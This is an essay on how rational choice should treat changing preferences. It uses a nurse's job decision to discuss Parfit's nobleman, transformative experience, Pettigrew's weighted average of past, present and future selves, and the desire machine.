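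Ines's preference for the night post may then be worth investigating despite conflicting with her principle. Suppose she asks what draws her to the job and realises that the shift starts at ten, so she could have supper with her father first, which is most of what she wanted the free evenings for. The model of Beisbart and colleagues could not have produced this solution, because its list of sentences is fixed from the start and contained nothing about supper. Ines can keep her preference for the night post and replace "evenings first" with a principle about time with her father. That principle also supports her choices in the first two pairs if those better-paid jobs would keep her at work through supper.

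## Whose preferences count when a person will change?

Ines may reconcile her principles and preferences today and still want something else in ten years. Suppose she expects to care less by then about her father's company and much more about being excellent at her job. She has to decide now whether to act on her current preferences or the ones she expects to have.

### Learning something and wanting something new

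Some preferences change only because a person learns a fact. Someone choosing between two lottery tickets has no preference until they hear that the left one has won. They then prefer the left one, but they wanted a winning ticket all along. In other cases, the things a person wants for their own sake change, as when a child who dreamed of driving trains grows up to find trains dull.

Information can cause either kind of change. Suppose a sociable man learns that someone he loved has died, and he then loses all interest in parties. The news has changed what he wants for its own sake, without making parties a worse means to anything he wanted.

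A theory based on considered reasons can accommodate a change in preference that comes from applying the same reasons to new facts. If Ines comes to prefer the hospital because she learns that its patients stay for months, her earlier self would have agreed had she known. But if she comes to care more about mastery for its own sake, her earlier and later selves may know the same facts and reason equally well. Reflection then supports a different basis for choice at each time, and neither self can point to a mistake the other has made.

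Stigler and Becker assumed constant tastes, so they would look for a change in Ines's skills or circumstances instead. That is often worth trying. But drugs, adolescence and pregnancy act on the brain, and they probably sometimes change what people ultimately want.

Formal models of preference change mostly address narrower questions than hers. Sven Ove Hansson and Till Grüne-Yanoff ask how the rest of a ranking should adjust once one preference changes, and answer that it should change as little as possible. Suppose Ines ranks the clinic above a school post and the school above the hospital, then comes to prefer the hospital to the clinic. She can move the hospital to the top or the clinic to the bottom. Either way she reverses two of her three comparisons, so to break the tie Hansson adds a list of the options most open to revision. Richard Bradley similarly models how strengths of desire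 adjust, by extending the rule for updating probabilities.

Neither model explains why the first preference changed. In Dietrich and List's theory, it changes because different reasons come to motivate the person, but how the person weighs those reasons stays fixed. Another approach measures how committed people are to their preferences. Imagine two medical students who prefer medicine to physics equally strongly, but with commitments of 8 and 6. Both are shaken by a patient's death, an experience with an intensity of 7. Only the second student switches to physics, because the intensity exceeds that student's commitment but not the first student's.

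Commitment in this sense is different from strength. A lover's desperate desire can fade within days, while almost nobody loses their mild preference for $1,010 over $1,000. The model is hard to test, though, because researchers would have to measure an experience's intensity without looking at whether it changed the person's preferences.

### The nobleman and the new parent

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit describes a young Russian nobleman who will inherit large estates in several years. He is a socialist and wants to give the land to the peasants, but he fears that his ideals will fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise not to consent, even if he later asks her to. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them, she should regard the man who asks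 as a corrupted later self.

In middle age, he may ask her to release the land. He may have learned nothing new about peasants or estates, and may think he has simply grown up. If rational choice depends only on the preferences a person has when choosing, he was right to sign as a young man and is also right to try to undo it later.

The nobleman knows what he is afraid of becoming, but in *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul discusses people who can't foresee how they will value an outcome. An experience is epistemically transformative if nobody can know what it is like without having it, and personally transformative if it changes what a person most cares about. Paul's main example is having a first child, which may be both. Prospective parents usually try to imagine their future, but Paul argues that this fails, and that statistics about other parents are too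 coarse to show how a particular person will experience parenthood.

In *Transformative experience and decision theory*, Pettigrew replies that people can treat their future utilities like any other unknown fact. Suppose that among nurses who resembled Ines when they took such a hospital post, 60% came to value it at 90 and 40% at 40. Ines's best estimate of its later value to her is 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 40 = 70. She can make this estimate without knowing how it feels to be any of those nurses. The philosophers Tom Dougherty, Sophie Horowitz and Paulina Sliwa similarly argue that people can learn from testimony how good an experience is without learning what it is like.

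Paul objects that a choice based on other people's reports is inauthentic. Pettigrew answers that Ines would be consulting the nurses to learn about herself. If she found they were unlike her in every other respect, she would stop relying on their reports, whereas someone who simply deferred to the majority would continue to.

Paul proposes that people ask whether they want to discover what the new life is like. This gives them a basis for deciding, but it fits badly with Paul's demand for authenticity, which involves imagining the outcome from the inside. It is also little help to someone who wants to discover what two incompatible lives are like.

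Even if Ines can predict her later preferences perfectly, she still has to decide how much they matter.

### Present preferences or later ones

The simplest rule is to follow present preferences. The philosopher Yoaav Isaacs thinks changing utilities pose no special problem, because a person should maximise expected utility using their current beliefs and utilities. If Ines already wants her older self to be content, also counting her older self's preferences would count that wish twice. But some people don't care whether their older selves are content, and the rule lets them ignore their later preferences completely.

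The opposite rule is to use the preferences the person will have when the outcome occurs. This rule can justify a plainly bad choice. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) describes Deborah, who wants a baby but is carrying a virus. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at about the age of forty. If she waits three months, there will be no such risk. But if she conceives now, she will probably love that child too much to exchange them for any other. She can therefore predict that she will be glad she didn't wait, but that prediction is a terrible reason not to wait.

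A person's preferences can also change so that, whatever they choose, they will later prefer another option. *Can unstable preferences provide a stable standard of well-being?* (2010) gives the example of someone who will prefer being single if they marry, and will prefer being married if they stay single. Its author, Krister Bykvist, argues that we risk inconsistency if we hold both that people's desires determine what is good for them and that people must prefer what is better for them.

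One response is to use different rules for different kinds of preference. In the blog post *L. A. Paul on transformative experience and decision theory II*, Pettigrew compares three choices whose effects lie twenty years ahead:

- A fan of Disney's water parks can pay £100 to join a twenty-year waiting list, but will no longer enjoy the parks by then.
- Someone can accept a dream job abroad that starts in twenty years, but will by then value a friendship at home even more than the job.
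- A liberal can fix the immigration policy of twenty years' time, but will have illiberal opinions by then.

Pettigrew thinks the fan should go by future tastes and the liberal by present convictions. The friendship case is less clear, because both present and future preferences seem relevant, and so does how long the person will have each. He suggests adding up the moral value of an outcome by present standards, the value of attachments at every time from now on, and the value of enjoyments at the times they occur.

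This is plausible, but it relies on a distinction the people involved may not accept. The liberal thinks opinions about immigration can be correct or incorrect, so sees no reason to defer to a later self who has them wrong. The older, illiberal person will say the same about the younger one. A follower of Hume, who denies that preferences can be correct, can't agree with either.

### Counting only what lasts

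Another proposal is to give more weight to desires that last. On stability-adjusted theories of welfare, fulfilling a desire benefits a person more the stronger the desire has been on average over its lifetime, and the longer the person has had it. An enraged driver's desire to shout at someone may be stronger than his desire to finish his book has ever been, but he has wanted to finish the book for years, so finishing it may benefit him more.

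The effect of time has to level off. If we multiplied strength by years, a wish of strength 1 held for fifty years would count for 50 and outweigh a desire of strength 9 held for five years, which would count for 45. If we multiplied strength by the square root of the years instead, the stronger desire would count for more, at about 20 to the wish's 7.

A theory of rational choice could adopt the same rule, which would sensibly discount what Ines wants as she leaves an interview. The evidence on how stable people's preferences are suggests that many answers would fail such a test. The rule helps less with a lasting change, because averages ignore its direction. Ines's desire for mastery will rise while her desire for her father's company falls. A desire that rises from 2 to 6 counts the same as one that falls from 6 to 2, although the first is strong and the second weak when the person gets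 what they want.

Averaging may also give Ines's present values less weight than she would accept. If she keeps them for ten years and has her later values for thirty, her present values contribute only a quarter of the average, so her choice would depend mainly on values she does not yet hold.

### Adding up the selves

Pettigrew, who wrote his book after a long time trying to decide whether to adopt a child, suggests that he should think of himself as a collective of past, present and future selves with different values. The utility of an outcome is then a weighted average of the utilities these selves assign to it.

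He does not average the selves' beliefs, because they all want to get the facts right and Ines's present beliefs can already take account of everything she knows about her past ones. But the selves have no such shared aim for their desires, so a later self could complain if the present one considered only her own.

Suppose Ines gives no weight to her past and expects her values to change in the same way whichever job she takes. As before, both jobs would give her comfort, with the hospital adding a 60% chance of mastering her profession and the clinic adding evenings with her father.

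| | Comfort | Mastery | Evenings with her father | Clinic | Hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines now | 20 | 30 | 35 | 55 | 38 |
| Ines later | 10 | 100 | 20 | 30 | 70 |

With equal weights, the clinic is worth 0.5 × 55 + 0.5 × 30 = 42.5 and the hospital 0.5 × 38 + 0.5 × 70 = 54, so she should choose the hospital. If she gives her present self a weight of 0.8, the clinic is worth 50 and the hospital 44.4, so she should choose the clinic. If w is the weight on the present, the two jobs tie when

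55w + 30(1 − w) = 38w + 70(1 − w),

which gives w = 40/57, or about 0.70. Above that weight the clinic wins, and below it the hospital does.

The weights also determine how much her uncertainty about the future matters. If she isn't sure that she will later value the hospital at 70, she can work out how high that value would have to be for the hospital to be the better choice. It would have to be above 98 with a weight of 0.8 on the present, but only above 47 with equal weights.

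The tipping point moves if the job itself causes the change. In Pettigrew's example, Aneri expects police work to make her value conformity more, but expects a job in conservation not to change her values. If the clinic would similarly leave Ines's values unchanged, her present and later selves would both value it at 55. The hospital would then be the better choice only if the weight on her present self was below 15/32, or about 0.47. Her later enthusiasm for the hospital counts for less here because, if she takes the clinic job, she will never come to prefer the hospital.

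### Measuring two selves on one scale

These calculations assume that 70 means the same to the later Ines as it does to the present one. But the unit of a utility scale is arbitrary. If we halved all the later Ines's numbers, they would represent her preferences just as well, but the tipping point would fall from 0.70 to 0.54. Pettigrew compares the problem to averaging temperatures when some are in Celsius and others in Fahrenheit.

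Where the zero is set on the later scale can also affect the comparison. If Ines's preferences will change in either job, adding 20 to all the later numbers raises both jobs' scores equally, so the comparison stays the same. But if only the hospital job would change her preferences, adding 20 raises only the hospital's score, because the later self who would use that scale exists only if she works there.

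Pettigrew thinks the numbers measure a real quantity. Someone who wants a thing more strongly will hope for it more, be more disappointed not to get it, and take greater risks for it. But the risks people will take aren't enough to put two selves on a common scale, because they only show how strongly a person wants one thing compared with others at the same time.

The economist John Harsanyi suggested comparing people by empathy. Ines could ask herself whether she would rather be her present self at the clinic or her later self at the hospital. Pettigrew doubts that this works in the cases that matter most, because people facing a great change may be unable to put themselves in their later selves' position.

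A mechanical alternative is to set each self's worst outcome at 0 and its best at 1. If the worst is having none of the three things in Ines's table and the best is having all of them, the tipping point is about 0.61. But the method assumes that every self cares equally about the difference between its best and worst outcomes, so someone who expects to become apathetic would have to give the apathetic self's weak wishes as much influence as strong ones.

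Pettigrew rejects these methods for comparing selves, but thinks a related one can work by matching intervals on the two scales. If Ines is confident that she will mind a day of toothache just as much in ten years as she does now, she can use the difference between a day with toothache and a day without it as a common unit. Her estimate will be rough, but that may be enough. For example, if her weight on the present is 0.9, the hospital can't score highest unless we multiply the later numbers by almost four.

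### What could justify the weights?

Pettigrew holds that rationality places few strict limits on the weights people give their past, present and future selves, though some weights are more reasonable than others. Following Parfit, he gives more weight to selves that share more of the present self's memories, beliefs and values. This protects people from feeling alienated from their own choices, and from dropping their values as soon as other values would be easier to satisfy. He also thinks people owe something to past selves whose sacrifices they now benefit from.

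In his earlier article, Pettigrew himself saw a danger in favouring selves similar to the present one. A person who decides against having a child because they give little weight to the parent they would become may just be showing "chauvinism or parochialism" about their current values. Asking which values they would like to have doesn't necessarily help, since that preference can change too. They may now want to value friends above family, but as a parent they would want the reverse.

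Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew’s Choosing for Changing Selves*, illustrates the difficulty with two cases. In the first, which is Pettigrew's, Fernando can bind himself to give a tenth of his pension to charity, but he knows that once he retires he will prefer to spend it on portraits of himself and his pets. Pettigrew thinks Fernando should bind himself, because Fernando is more closely connected to his present self than to his retired one. Burri then imagines Fernanda, who now wants the portraits but will later prefer to give to charity. The same argument implies that she should bind herself to buy the portraits.

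Many people would rather give more weight to whichever self has the better values. Pettigrew's framework allows this, as Burri notes, but it also allows almost anything else. Ines could decide on the clinic first, pick a weight of 0.75 afterwards and still satisfy every formal requirement. Much of the sympathy for binding the nobleman also comes from approval of his values, in his case his generosity. If he had been a young miser who expected to grow generous, fewer people would want his wife to keep her promise.

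Ines can still use the weighted sum to work out how confident she has to be about the weights. If she would give her present self a weight of at least 0.8 on every view she finds reasonable, she can take the clinic job without settling on an exact number.

### The desire machine

If later preferences count at all, people may have a reason to acquire desires that are easy to satisfy. *The Desire Machine* describes a machine that alters a person's brain so that they want everything that happens. Nothing frustrates them again, and they sink into lethargy because they see no reason to change anything. The paper is about what is good for a person, but each of the rules for rational choice must also account for the machine.

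A person who follows their present preferences will usually reject the machine. If Ines wants her father to recover from an illness, she doesn't want to become someone who would be just as pleased if he didn't. But the paper objects that judging changes in desire by the desires a person has beforehand would make nearly all such changes irrational, because people are less likely to bring about what they no longer want. By that standard, giving up the desires of childhood would have been a mistake. The objection is too strong as it stands, since children also want to grow up and can welcome some changes in themselves, but it does show that the rule favours whatever a person happens to want first.

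Following later preferences would justify using the machine. Suppose someone could acquire either a desire to go to Mars or a desire to take up woodworking. Each desire favours its own fulfilment, so the obvious tiebreaker is that woodworking is easier. By the same reasoning, a desire for something that has already happened is better still. Requiring desires to be stable does not avoid this result, because the machine's effects could last for life.

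The weighted sum is also vulnerable. Suppose an operation would make Ines value the hospital job at 200, whatever it was like. Even with a weight of 0.8 on her present self, the hospital would be worth 0.8 × 38 + 0.2 × 200 = 70.4, compared with the clinic's 50. A higher weight on her present self only raises the value the operation would have to produce. At 0.99, she should still have the operation and take the hospital job if the operation would make her value the job at more than 1,713.

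Pettigrew can reply that the altered self would be so unlike Ines that it deserves very little weight. If she gave it 0.05, the hospital would fall to 46.1, below the clinic. But people who change greatly for good reasons also become very unlike their earlier selves, so their later selves would get the same low weight. Goldstein, who adapts Pettigrew's rule for AI systems that let people change their goals, suggests penalising "utility sweetening". For people, such a penalty would have to distinguish the operation from learning to love one's work, although both raise the value of something the person would get anyway.

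A subtler option is to change how a theory adds up desires. Hemmerich (2023), in *Trivially Satisfied Desires*, argues that desire theories of welfare need some principle of aggregation, and that trivially satisfied desires are a problem for these theories. A person can gain by adding trivial desires whether a theory counts the total satisfied or the proportion satisfied. If it counts the proportion, the person can also gain by getting rid of difficult desires.

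A different defence appeals to reflective equilibrium and holds that the desires the machine would give a person are not a coherent extension of their present ones. *The Desire Machine* replies that most adults' desires are not a coherent extension of those they had at five either, and that this is not irrational. It adds that observation keeps adjusting people's beliefs to the world, but it is unclear what would play that role for desires.

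The paper's own solution is that some desires are more fitting than others, and that satisfying a more fitting desire benefits a person more. A desire for the injustices that actually occur is unfitting, so satisfying it brings the person little or no benefit. Fittingness can depend on who has the desire, since it is fitting for a dog to want dog food but not for its owner to want it.

This solution handles the machine well, but it means that a person's own attitudes no longer set the whole standard. Someone then has to judge which desires are fitting for Ines, and her family might think it unfitting for a talented nurse to want a quiet clinic. A theory of rational choice needs this solution less than a theory of welfare does. It can rule out the machine because Ines wants her father to be well, and being pleased whatever happens to him would not make him well.

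### Does it help to start from reasons?

Ines can avoid some of these conflicts by looking at her reasons instead of her preferences between jobs. If she expects to prefer the hospital in ten years only because her father will have moved abroad, her present and future selves do not disagree. The same is true of the fan of the water parks if the underlying reason is to enjoy holidays, because that reason favours the parks now but will count against them in twenty years.

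Basing choices on underlying reasons makes conflicts between a person's present and future selves rarer, but doesn't remove them. Comfort, mastery and evenings with her father matter to Ines at both times, but she will weigh them differently, so the conflict in her table remains. People can also lose a reason altogether, as the nobleman fears he will.

It also lets her ask why the weights will change. She has grounds to defer to the later weights now if she would care more about mastery because she had learned what skilled work is like, since those weights would be better informed, but she has grounds to resist them if the only cause would be ambitious colleagues wearing her down. Pettigrew's Giang values seriousness in everything but would like to value frivolity a little more, and he expects that spending time with his friend Gail would lead him to do so. He can give weight to his more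 frivolous later self for reasons he already accepts. The nobleman can't, because he regards his expected change as corruption.

This lets the present self decide which changes are improvements, but the later self may disagree. If Ines came to share her colleagues' ambition, she might say that they had taught her to take her work seriously. Neither self can settle the dispute by reflecting harder on her own reasons.

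Ines may not have to decide how to weigh her present and later preferences before she chooses. If the hospital will still hire her in ten years, she can take the clinic job now and leave her later self free to move, though she would lose ten years of practice. The weights matter most when a choice can't be undone, such as having a child or, as the nobleman intended, giving away the land.
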